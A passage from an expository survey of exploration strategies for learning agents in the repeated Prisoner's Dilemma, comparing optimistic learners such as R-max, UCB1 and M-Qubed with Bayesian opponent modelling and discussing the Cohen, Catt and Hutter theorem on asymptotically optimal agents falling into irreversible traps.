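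Suppose R-max plays this game with *R*max = 5 and happens to cooperate in the first round, earning 3. In its model, cooperating can now guarantee no more than 3, while defecting still guarantees 5, so it defects in round two and earns 5. In round three it defects again, but the other player also defects, and it earns 1. It then briefly mixes the two actions, until it cooperates against a defection and earns 0. It has now seen all four outcomes, so its model is correct. Defecting guarantees the most, so it defects in every round from then on.

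Once R-max has defected, grim trigger never cooperates again, whatever R-max does. Tit-for-tat would cooperate again after a single cooperative move from R-max, but R-max has no reason to make one because it treats the other player's choices as beyond its influence. Against either opponent, it ends up with 1 per round, where steady cooperation would have earned 3. R-max still succeeds by the theorem's standard, because the benchmark does not include the extra 2 per round from cooperation.

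## The view that optimism is unsafe where a move cannot be undone

R-max can permanently lose a cooperative partner and still meet its guarantee, because the guarantee does not account for the partner's goodwill. Some researchers go further and argue that an agent's never having tried a move is no reason to try it if the move might have permanent consequences. They argue that an agent that insists on finding out will eventually do itself irreparable harm. Simple arithmetic supports this claim for particular opponents, and a 2020 theorem supports it for a class of learning agents.

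### What one defection costs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, with a discount factor of 0.95, cooperating with grim trigger in every round is worth 60. A learner that defects at once gets 5, and its best reply to the permanent punishment that follows is to defect as well, for 1 per round:

$$5 + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 24.$$

The probe (an action taken at least partly to learn how the other party will respond) has cost 36.

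Against tit-for-tat, the learner can defect once, accept a payoff of 0 in the next round while the other player punishes it, and then go on cooperating:

$$5 + 0.95 \times 0 + 0.95^2 \times 60 = 59.15.$$

Here the same probe costs 0.85. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives general formulas of this kind for a learner facing a fixed opponent. One of its results is that the best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger itself, which means cooperating while trust lasts and defecting once it has gone. (This requires a reasonably patient learner.)

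Patience widens the difference between the two opponents.

| Discount factor | Endless cooperation | Cost of a probe against grim trigger | Cost of a probe against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 16 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 36 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 196 | 0.97 |

With discount factor γ, the loss against grim trigger is 2γ/(1 − γ) − 2, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The loss against tit-for-tat is 3γ − 2, which stays below 1.

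Optimistic learners calculate neither figure. UCB1 defects by round two whoever the opponent is. Planning ahead does not prevent this. R-max in its original form plans against the other player's most harmful reply, but a simpler relative treats the other player as part of the environment and learns an MDP with two states, "trusted" and "provoked". Suppose this learner can tell the states apart and regards an action as known after a single try. At the start it knows nothing, so it values both actions at 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. Suppose it cooperates first and earns 3. Cooperating once more and then defecting looks worth 3 + 0.95 × 100 = 98, but defecting immediately still looks worth 100, so it defects in round two and earns 5. In round three it is in the provoked state, where it has tried nothing, so it spends one round on each action, earning 0 and 1. From then on it defects for 1 per round.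 Its discounted total is about 25. UCB1 earns less because it keeps going back to cooperation in the provoked state and earns 0 each time.

The learner would compute the same figure of 100 for tit-for-tat, for grim trigger and for an opponent that never retaliates. How much the learner loses by probing depends on the opponent's response, but the optimistic value does not reflect that response until the learner has taken the loss.

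A first defection that goes unpunished can also mislead. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of environments for testing how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners, includes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which one partner punishes permanently after a single defection and another only after two. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), which tests agents built on language models in the same environment, lists the payoffs used here. In the simplified game above, one defection against the two-strikes partner is worth 5 + 0.95 × 60 = 62, which is 2 more than never defecting. Against the stricter partner, it is worth 36 less than never defecting. Since no player can find out in advance which partner it has, *Melting Pot 2.0* recommends cooperating. Against the two-strikes partner, the optimistic planner just described instead defects in round two, sees that it has earned 5 and is apparently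 still trusted, and records defection as an action that will always earn 5. It therefore defects again, which uses up the second strike, and finishes with about 29.

### Optimal from wherever the agent ends up

Grim trigger is one example of an opponent, chosen because it is severe. The general argument starts from what researchers can reasonably require of a learner when they assume almost nothing about its environment.

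Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two standards. Their environments are all those that a computer program could generate, where the program takes the history so far and the agent's latest action and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Such an environment need not be ergodic, its rules can change over time, and it never restarts. The value of an agent's policy π at a given moment is the discounted reward it will earn from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment μ of the class,

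$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the best value anyone could achieve and $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before time *t*. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. An agent that meets only the weak standard may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. With two slot machines, for instance, the strong standard requires the probability of choosing the better machine to approach 1, while the weak one only requires its share of all plays to approach 1.

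Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent with computable discounting can meet the strong standard in this class. Researchers later found randomized agents that meet it under suitable discounting.

$V^*_\mu$ is the best value available *from the agent's current situation*, whatever the agent did to get there, as in Strehl and Littman's definition of an efficient learner. With payoffs divided by 5, a learner that has provoked grim trigger and now defects in every round has a value of 0.2, which is also the best possible value in the provoked state. The gap is therefore zero and the learner counts as optimal, although a learner that had never defected would have a value of 0.6. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent could enter a "hell" state, never get out, and still count as optimal, and they thought this was probably unavoidable for learning in environments that aren't ergodic.

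Researchers accept such a forgiving standard because, as Strehl and Littman argued, an uninformed learner can only guess at an irrevocable first move. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, quantifies the loss with an example from Hutter's earlier work. In one environment, action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and action β to a reward of 1 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Any fixed first choice loses all *m* points over *m* steps in one environment, and a coin toss loses *m*/2 on average in both, so no learner can keep its regret low in every environment.

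Leike warns readers to take asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", because it provides "no incentive to the agent to avoid traps in the environment". The standard even requires an agent to explore every trap in case it contains a reward. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the observation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

The standard is meaningful again where mistakes are reversible. Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if an agent that acts as badly as possible until time *t*, and then switches to the best policy, gives up less and less of the value available from that point as *t* grows. In recoverable environments, given some conditions on discounting, an agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has regret that grows more slowly than time. Tit-for-tat meets this condition if the learner becomes more patient over time, because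 the loss from past defection then disappears as a share of the total. A learner that has just defected can still get 57 of the possible 60, or 297 of 300 at a discount factor of 0.99. Against grim trigger it can get only 20 of 60, or 100 of 300, and it loses two-thirds of the value however patient it is. Under constant discounting even tit-for-tat fails the condition, since the 3 missing points never shrink, and Leike acknowledges that the condition is very strong in that case.

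### The theorem that an optimal agent must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) supplies the proof that Leike's remark lacked. It shows that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction.

Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring, and a fixed, computable way of acting for *k* steps from that situation brings the event about with at least some probability ε above zero. They prove that, for strongly asymptotically optimal agents, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, for whom every event either happens or stops being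 accessible from situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The paper's title comes from choosing the agent's destruction as the event. Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers any definition. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. They argue that for a person or an autopilot, losing every means of self-destruction would imply losing nearly every other ability as well, though they concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. Psychiatric hospitals, for example, recognize that a patient who can use even a pen still has the means of self-destruction.

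The theorem requires one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, meaning near-maximal rewards for almost all of the future the agent cares about. Individual rewards can still reach the maximum infinitely often. The assumption is mild, and they say the result applies even without it to every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time.

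The proof works by inventing a heaven that the agent can't rule out. Suppose an agent has paid its supplier late for ten weeks running on exactly four occasions, and never does so again although it often has the chance. Now picture a second environment that behaves just like the real one until the agent completes a fifth run of ten late payments. From then on it hands out the maximum reward forever. If a computer program can generate the real environment, another can generate this one, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it too. The agent can't tell the two apart, because they differ only after a fifth run that never comes. But in the second environment, whenever the agent is one late payment short of completing the fifth run, the best available value is 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, by the No Heaven assumption. The gap therefore never closes, which contradicts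 the guarantee. So there can't have been a last run. (Strictly, the agent might stop short of ever being one payment away. The proof excludes this by going up one step at a time, from runs of one payment to runs of two, and so on.)

Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. In any situation that keeps recurring, the agent carries out every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often. The rest follows quickly. If each run has at least probability ε of causing the disaster, the chance of surviving *N* separate runs is at most

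$$(1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

which goes to zero. With ε at 1%, it is already below 1% after 500 runs.

Grim trigger is a simple example. With payoffs divided by 5, endless cooperation has a value of 0.6, the highest possible, so the No Heaven assumption holds. The agent can defect in any round while trust lasts, and a defection always provokes permanent punishment. This punishment can't become inaccessible before it happens, because only a defection ends the trust. An agent with the guarantee therefore provokes grim trigger with probability 1.

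Such an agent also loses a lot against a forgiving opponent, because it can't limit itself to single probes. Leike shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must repeatedly explore for an entire "effective horizon", the stretch of time after which the remaining future hardly counts. At a discount factor of 0.95, the rounds after the 59th carry less than 5% of the total weight. For all the agent knows, its opponent might reward anyone who defects 59 times in a row. Against tit-for-tat, defecting 59 times and then returning to cooperation is worth about 26, counted from the first defection, while steady cooperation from the same round is worth 60. The agent therefore loses about 34 by exploring, nearly as much as it would lose by provoking grim trigger.

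One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something enormous. An agent with the guarantee has to jump to find out, even if it also thinks flying is unlikely.

### Why Thompson sampling is caught too

The proof uses only the agent's guarantee, so it applies equally to agents that explore for reasons other than optimism, such as Thompson sampling agents, which act on a randomly drawn hypothesis.

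Suppose a purchasing program uses Thompson sampling and assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that its supplier tolerates late payment, and 99% to the hypothesis that one late payment ends all credit. Both hypotheses predict that punctual payments will go smoothly, so making them never changes these probabilities. Each time the program draws a hypothesis, it has a 1% chance of drawing the tolerant supplier and paying late. The chance that it has paid late at least once is 63% after 100 draws and 95% after 300. Thompson sampling therefore only delays the late payment that an optimistic program would make immediately.

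Even if the supplier survives one test, that test does not settle the question permanently. Leike describes an environment in which a two-step path gives no reward at first, but may unlock at some unknown time *k* and give a high reward from then on. Trying the path at time *t* rules out every *k* up to *t* but no later ones. A Thompson sampling agent will eventually draw one of the later hypotheses, because each keeps its probability until the agent tests it. The agent therefore keeps trying the path forever, even if it never unlocks.

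Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike proved only that its *expected* gap goes to zero, and expressly left open whether it also meets the weak standard. This probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling has the "try everything" property in any case. They make the same claim about two other agents, BayesExp and Inq, which explore when they expect to gain a lot of information.

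Cohen and colleagues also ran all three agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Dispensers gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and a trap gave −30 in every step from then on. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. In 20 simulated runs, the three agents explored until they fell into traps. This is useful evidence that the harm can occur in finite time, but because traps were so common, it is only weak evidence about settings where they are rare. The agents were also approximations that planned only six steps ahead.

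Cohen called the result of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* "nothing too surprising" in a post announcing the paper. He summed up his attitude as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or another trusted party explore instead.

### How much of this applies to agents people might build

The theorem assumes a guarantee that covers every computable environment, which UCB1 lacks. Cohen and colleagues point out that upper confidence bounds have no obvious extension to environments without a finite set of states, and that optimism achieves even weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the optimistic algorithms in common use. The case against those algorithms rests on the arithmetic, which requires no limit and no exotic hypotheses. UCB1 defects against grim trigger because it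 begins by playing every action once, rather than to rule out a hidden heaven.

Prior knowledge is the most natural way to avoid this problem. The proof requires an agent that takes seriously the possibility that a fifth run of late payments might bring endless reward, which no purchasing manager does. An agent that starts from a short list of realistic environments doesn't have to try everything, and the optimistic agent with a finite list, described in the first section, eventually stops exploring. But a short list doesn't protect the agent if it contains both a supplier who tolerates late payment and one who never forgives it. The optimistic agent expects more reward from the tolerant supplier, so it starts with that hypothesis and tests it on the real one. To avoid this, it needs knowledge about retaliation in particular. An agent that weighs the possible loss against the possible gain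 may also decide at some point to stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable, although the agent then loses the guarantee.

The theorem also sets no time by which the disaster must happen. An agent could be perfectly cautious for a trillion steps, then begin exploring, and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike makes the same point about all the standards in the thesis, under which any finite number of steps is irrelevant and an agent "can be arbitrarily lazy". The theorem therefore doesn't show that a program running for 10,000 rounds is unsafe, and the optimality guarantee is no reason to trust it over those rounds.

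Practical agents also tend to explore less over time, and how fast they cut back affects how likely they are to ever defect. Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores in round *t* with probability 1/*t*, choosing between the two actions at random when it does, and otherwise cooperates. Over 10,000 rounds, its chance of never defecting is about 0.6%. If it explores with probability 1/*t*² instead, that chance is about 36%, even in a game that goes on forever. However, the second learner may never find out that its opponent would have tolerated defection. Cutting back in this way doesn't help UCB1 or optimistic initialization, because they prioritize the untried action, and a single defection makes grim trigger defect forever.

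Discounting is a weaker defence than it looks. Cohen and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent discounts, so their theorem also applies to impatient agents. Discounting only makes a distant loss look smaller. Valued from round one, a defection in round 100 loses 0.22 points, but valued from round 100 it loses 36, and whoever owns the agent then has to bear that loss. A sufficiently short-sighted agent has nothing to regret, because with a discount factor below 0.5 the extra 2 points from defecting against grim trigger outweigh everything that follows. Leike makes a similar observation about an agent that looks only one step ahead, calling it "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

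One defence of optimism is that hardly anyone plays grim trigger, and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) offers it some support. It analyses two learners that remember only the previous round of a repeated donation game, in which each can give up some payoff to provide the other with a larger benefit. When exploration is rare, only three fixed rules can be stable if both players follow them: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When the benefit is four times the payoff given up and the players are very patient, a small amount of exploration makes mutual grim trigger unstable, while win-stay, lose-shift holds. Permanent punishment may therefore die out where everyone explores a little, because it lowers the punisher's payoff too. This is reassuring about populations of learners that adjust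 to each other over a long time, but less so about a supplier with a fixed policy, or a single relationship in which the first offence comes before anyone has adjusted. The grim trigger in that analysis is also mild, because with a memory of one round it resumes cooperation if both players ever happen to cooperate at the same time.

Too much caution can also be harmful when the opponent forgives. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, a Bayesian learner facing tit-for-tat settled into cooperation after a few exploratory moves. It never learned to cooperate with a harder variant called "three tit for tat", but a learner that explored more did. A player that never experimented would have avoided grim trigger's punishment, but could have stayed stuck in mutual defection with a partner willing to cooperate.

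The theorem itself leaves room for a good outcome, because an event narrower than the agent's own destruction can be inaccessible without the agent having lost anything it needs. If a company's bank pays every invoice automatically on the due date, the purchasing program can't pay late, so it can experiment with order sizes and delivery dates without endangering its credit through late payment. Cohen and colleagues compare such arrangements to bringing up children. Parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child can break an arm but not its neck. Meanwhile, the child is meant to learn which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Parents can do this because they already know which falls are fatal. That knowledge is harder to get with a strategic opponent, because whether a late payment is fatal depends on how the supplier chooses to respond.

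## The view that optimism can lead learners to cooperate

In the previous section, the learner started from peace and hadn't tried defection, so its probes were provocations. Some relationships start from conflict instead. Two firms that have undercut each other for years know how much they earn in a price war but have hardly any data on a truce, so an optimistic learner in one of those firms would be drawn to try cooperation. On this view, optimism favours whatever is untried, which is the conciliatory move when the parties are locked in mutual punishment.

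### The same bonus in peace and in conflict

A simple learner with the count-based bonus β/√*N* illustrates the effect. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, with payoffs divided by 5 and β set to 0.5, and chooses whichever move has the higher average payoff plus bonus.

| History | Cooperate: average + bonus | Defect: average + bonus | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful (25 cooperations, 1 defection) | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 | 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 | Defect |
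| Hostile (1 cooperation, 25 defections) | 0.00 + 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | Cooperate |

Suppose the other player in the hostile case follows tit-for-tat from now on. The learner cooperates and earns 0, which lowers the value of cooperating to 0.35. That is still above 0.30, so it cooperates again, and this time the other player does too. The average payoff for cooperating then rises every round, and the learner never goes back to defecting. If the other player instead defects forever, the learner tries cooperation six times, the last time after nearly 15,000 rounds of defection, and then never tries it again.

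The payoffs also favour testing an opponent with cooperation rather than defection. With the original payoffs and discount factor, a player who ends mutual defection with tit-for-tat can expect 57 points, against 20 for continuing to defect. A player who offers one round of cooperation to a grim trigger opponent that is already punishing loses 1 point, compared with 36 for defecting against one that is still cooperating.

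But only the bonuses swap between the two rows of the table. Defecting has the higher average payoff in both, so the bonus for cooperating has to make up the difference before the learner will try it. With β at 0.1, the learner in the hostile history values cooperating at 0.10 and defecting at 0.22, so it never tries cooperating. At the same β, the learner in the peaceful history still defects. Ending a conflict therefore takes more optimism than starting one.

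A simulation by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, supports the point about direction. They placed 40,000 learners on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, gaining reputation by cooperating and losing it by defecting. Cooperation rose when learners with a worse reputation than their neighbours explored more and those with a better one explored less, and it fell when the researchers reversed this. Exploring often leads a habitual defector to cooperate but leads a habitual cooperator to defect. These learners explored at random, though, so the result concerns who explores, not the effect of optimism itself.

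### How M-Qubed combines optimism with caution

Crandall and Goodrich (2011) make the most developed case for this view in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm, M-Qubed (from "Max or Minimax Q-learning"), plays repeated games with access to its own payoffs and the other player's past moves, but not the other player's payoffs. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The table above shows their Prisoner's Dilemma.

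M-Qubed treats the last joint action as its state, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it has four states, one for each combination of moves in the previous round. For each state *s* and action *a* it keeps an estimate *Q(s,a)* of the discounted payoff to come. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

Here *r* is the payoff just received, *V(s′)* is the average value of the actions in the next state, weighted by how likely M-Qubed is to take them, and α is the learning rate, about 0.1 in this game. Every estimate starts at the highest possible value, which is 20 with a discount factor of 0.95.

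The estimates then fall slowly. The first round of mutual defection lowers an estimate from 20 to 19.92, and the first round of mutual cooperation lowers one to 19.96. M-Qubed keeps switching to whichever action now has the higher estimate, so the estimates fall roughly together until some pattern of play earns as much as they predict. Exploiting a partner forever would be worth 20, endless mutual cooperation 12 and endless mutual defection 4. The falling estimates reach 12 before they reach 4, so if the partner is willing to cooperate by then, the search stops at mutual cooperation. A learner whose estimates start low can settle into mutual defection without finding out that cooperation was available and worth more.

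Caution enters in two places. If no action in the current state has an estimate above what the maximin strategy would earn (4 in this game), M-Qubed plays the maximin strategy, which here means defecting. It also tracks its accumulated loss *L*, the total by which its payoffs have fallen short of the maximin value, and a cautious rule switches it to the maximin strategy permanently once *L* reaches a set tolerance. Until then it follows the cautious rule with probability

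$$\left(\frac{L}{L_{\text{tol}}}\right)^{10},$$

and otherwise follows its estimates. The tenth power keeps caution out of the way early on. At half the tolerance the probability is 0.1%, and at nine-tenths it is 35%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the settings in the paper give a tolerance of 200 to 400 points, enough to cooperate with a constant defector for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds. Crandall and Goodrich choose the learning rate so that the estimates should reach the maximin level at about the time the losses reach the tolerance. Optimism thus gets a budget, and the search should be over when the budget runs out.

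### Which results depend on optimism and which on caution

Crandall and Goodrich prove that M-Qubed is secure, meaning that its long-run average payoff is at least the maximin value against any opponent. If its losses reach the tolerance, it plays the maximin strategy from then on. After *t* rounds, its expected average is therefore at most (*L*tol + *v*)/*t* below the maximin value *v*. With a tolerance of 400, this bound is about 0.04 after 10,000 rounds.

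This guarantee comes entirely from caution. In rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that knew M-Qubed's probabilities, M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first and reached the maximin value of 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds. A version without the maximin strategy lost to the same opponent for the whole run.

Optimism matters for cooperation. Crandall and Goodrich had M-Qubed play a copy of itself in ten games for 300,000 rounds. They compared its payoff with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair and efficient compromise, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation. M-Qubed came close to that benchmark in nine of the ten games. The exception required the players to take turns, and M-Qubed succeeded there once it could remember more than one round. Crandall and Goodrich then removed its components one at a time. The version with random instead of optimistic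 starting estimates did worst, while removing the maximin strategy made no clear difference.

They also ran tournaments with 17 learning algorithms in twelve games, again with 300,000 rounds per pairing. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616. Sarsa, a standard method with a similar update rule but random starting estimates and no cautious rule, came second with 0.600. The gap is small given that M-Qubed has two extra safeguards against bad outcomes.

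The algorithms' results differed more in evolutionary tournaments, where each algorithm's share of the population grew or shrank over 1,000 generations according to its payoffs. In randomly generated games where the players' interests partly or wholly coincided, M-Qubed's average share would have been near zero without optimism. In constant-sum games, optimism lowered its share because openness to compromise exposed it to losses. Removing the maximin strategy halved its share in these games.

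Results from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone give weaker support than these averages suggest. M-Qubed came first in the round-robin tournament, but its payoff of 0.301 was only a quarter of the way from mutual defection (0.2) to mutual cooperation (0.6). It was hard to get many of its partners to cooperate. Fictitious play, for example, always defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is the best reply to any record of the opponent's past moves. In the evolutionary version, M-Qubed ended with 1.4% of the population. The S algorithm, which took the other 98.6%, is also optimistic. It starts with a high aspiration level, which it adapts to what it earns. It repeats a move that meets this level and otherwise switches at random.

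M-Qubed also did well in an independent test. Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, drew random games with three actions per player and repeatedly eliminated the worst algorithm. The top three were all optimistic methods, with M-Qubed first, S second and UCB third. In a follow-up, they gave ordinary Q-learning a memory of the last joint action and made it discount old results. It then finished ahead of M-Qubed, which suggests that memory and forgetting account for part of M-Qubed's success. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, however, this improved Q-learner averaged 2.5 per round, while M-Qubed and S both averaged 3.0, the highest average available.

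### High starting values, or moving in step

Research on Q-learners, which use nearly the same update as M-Qubed, also links high starting values to cooperation. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that suitable starting values can take a pair of Q-learners from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Each mutual defection lowers the value of defecting towards what endless defection is worth, while the value of cooperating does not change because neither player is cooperating. Once the value of defecting falls below the value of cooperating, both players cooperate in the same round.

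The starting values have to be high, but not too high. Suppose exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 instead of 5. (At 5, win-stay, lose-shift isn't stable, because its one round of punishment doesn't outweigh the gain from defecting.) With a discount factor of 0.95, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 20 and about 39.5, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation between 39.5 and 60. Standard optimistic initialization would set both to 80, outside the range the proof covers. The proof also assumes self-play with a single table of values controlling both players, so neither has to try cooperating when the other might defect.

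In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) simulated separate Q-learners under 150,000 combinations of settings, running 100 games of a million rounds for each. Pairs were more likely to learn to cooperate if their initial value estimates equaled the value of endless mutual cooperation rather than that of mutual defection. Schaefer counted a pair as cooperative only if it would return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, so two grim trigger players did not qualify.

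It is unclear how long the advantage lasts. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs that never stop exploring and so keep moving between strategies. Their learners began with random values, and under some payoffs and settings they still spent more time in cooperative strategies than in constant defection. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, with slow enough learning, the share of time spent in each strategy eventually becomes the same regardless of where the learners start. If so, high starting values can bring cooperation sooner without making it more common in the long run.

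A rival explanation for cooperation between optimistic learners is that they follow the same deterministic rule. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) proved that two identical UCB learners always end up preferring to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither knows that the other exists. Apart from any random tie-breaks at the start, the two make the same move in every round. Each then gets 3 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so it comes to prefer cooperating. The proof also covers deterministic learners that aren't optimistic, such as one that alternates between the moves for a fixed period and then commits to the better one. Two ε-greedy learners with constant ε never learn to cooperate in the long run, because their random moves keep making their choices differ.

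Cooperation was less reliable when the two learners differed. With exploration bonuses of different sizes, 41.3% of 73,000 simulated UCB pairs ended up cooperating, and when one learner started earlier than the other, 37.7% of 71,000 did. UCB's results against its own copies are therefore poor evidence that optimism leads to cooperation, and the same doubt applies to M-Qubed's self-play results. Replacing M-Qubed's high starting estimates with random ones removes the optimism, but it also makes the two copies differ. This objection applies less to the tournaments, because M-Qubed also had to do well against other algorithms.

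### A partner that never forgives

Every opponent in Crandall and Goodrich's tournaments was a learner, and most learners will change their behaviour if doing so raises their payoffs, but grim trigger won't. M-Qubed chooses its first move at random, so it has an even chance of provoking grim trigger at once. If it cooperates, its estimate for cooperating soon drops just below its estimate for defecting, which is still at the initial 20, and it defects by round three at the latest. After that, its optimism leads it back to cooperation from time to time, but grim trigger keeps defecting. The estimates sink to 4, and M-Qubed settles into defecting for 0.2 a round.

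The cautious rule doesn't prevent this because it measures loss against the maximin value, which is also 0.2. R-max's guarantee uses the same benchmark. Over 300,000 rounds, M-Qubed ends up about 120,000 points behind a player that always cooperated, but its loss under the rule can hardly exceed 400.

M-Qubed also relies on a known range of payoffs to set its starting estimates, maximin strategy and tolerance. A purchasing program can't set them this way if the cost of losing its credit is unknown.

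Game length also matters. A program that trades once a second plays 300,000 rounds in three and a half days, but one that places weekly orders would need more than 5,700 years. In Bouzy and Métivier's games of 100 rounds, the top three methods learn faster and don't start with optimistic estimates, and M-Qubed's rank improved only as the games grew longer. M-Qubed also fell behind when each player had five or more actions, because the number of states to learn about grows with the number of joint actions.

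## The view that a probe must be worth its risk

UCB1 and R-max make the same opening moves whether nearly every supplier tolerates late payment or hardly any does. Thompson sampling uses these odds only when it draws a hypothesis. Other researchers want the learner to use them to compare a probe's possible gain with its possible loss. In their Bayesian approach, the learner assigns a probability to each strategy the other party might be following and revises these probabilities as it observes that party's behavior.

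### A defection as a gamble

Suppose the learner knows that the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is either grim trigger, with probability *p*, or an unconditional cooperator, who cooperates whatever happens. Cooperating forever is worth 60 against both. Defecting from now on is worth 24 against grim trigger and 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 against the unconditional cooperator, so on average it is worth

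$$24p + 100(1-p) = 100 - 76p.$$

Defecting brings more than 60 on average only if *p* is below 40/76, or about 0.53. If *p* is 0.4, the learner should defect, for an average of 69.6. If *p* is 0.7, it should cooperate, because defecting would bring only 46.8 on average.

An optimistic learner plans as if it will get the 100, so it defects whenever *p* is below 1. At *p* = 0.99, it gives up a certain 60 for an expected 24.76.

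The threshold depends little on how patient the learner is. It equals 1/(2γ), where γ is the discount factor, so it is 0.56 at γ = 0.90 and 0.51 at γ = 0.99. A more patient learner has more to lose from provoking grim trigger, but also more to gain from finding an opponent who never retaliates.

### What the answer is worth

In this example, the learner can't use what it learns by defecting. After the first defection, it should keep defecting against either opponent, so it could fix its whole plan in advance. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) defines the value of information as how much the information is expected to improve future decisions. By that definition, the information from this probe has no value, and the defection is purely a bet on the payoffs.

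Identifying the opponent becomes valuable if it might be tit-for-tat, because the learner should cooperate with tit-for-tat but keep defecting against an unconditional cooperator. A sensible plan is to defect in round one and cooperate in round two, when the learner must move before seeing the reaction to its defection. If the opponent cooperates in round two, it is the unconditional cooperator, and the learner defects from then on. If it defects, the learner cooperates again in round three, when tit-for-tat would return to cooperation. An opponent that still defects in round three must be grim trigger, so the learner stops cooperating.

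| Plan | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always defect | 100 | 24 | 24 |
| Defect once, then adapt | 98.1 | 59.15 | 22.15 |

If the learner thinks it has an 80% chance of facing tit-for-tat and a 20% chance of facing the unconditional cooperator, the adaptive plan is worth 66.9 points. A learner that had to fix all its moves in advance could earn at most 60, by cooperating throughout, so the information is worth about 7 points. But if the probabilities are 60% for tit-for-tat, 20% for grim trigger and 20% for the unconditional cooperator, the adaptive plan is worth 59.5, and the learner is slightly better off not probing.

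### Learners that model their opponents

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch developed this approach for computer programs in the late 1990s. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they built a learner that models its rival and explores the rival's behaviour to improve the model. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, it did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, and exploration improved its results significantly.

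*Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1999) examines a drawback of exploration. An exploratory action may improve the learner's model of its opponent but leave the learner in a much worse position. A learner with a single model cannot foresee this, because the harm comes from the model's errors.

Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, therefore replaced the single model with a "mixed opponent model", a probability distribution over several models, like the 20, 60 and 20% just used. Their learner looks ahead from each action and adds up what that action contributes in the long run to the expected payoff and to knowledge of the opponent. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding an almost optimal plan against a given mixture, and a method for building a mixture that fits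 the opponent's past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lookahead beat the other exploration methods they tried. The game is a fair test because one defection can do lasting harm. However, the learner can anticipate only the opponents in its mixture.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea into a general formula. Their learner is uncertain about the game as well as about the other players. In a repeated game with known payoffs, the value of action *a* under beliefs *b* reduces to

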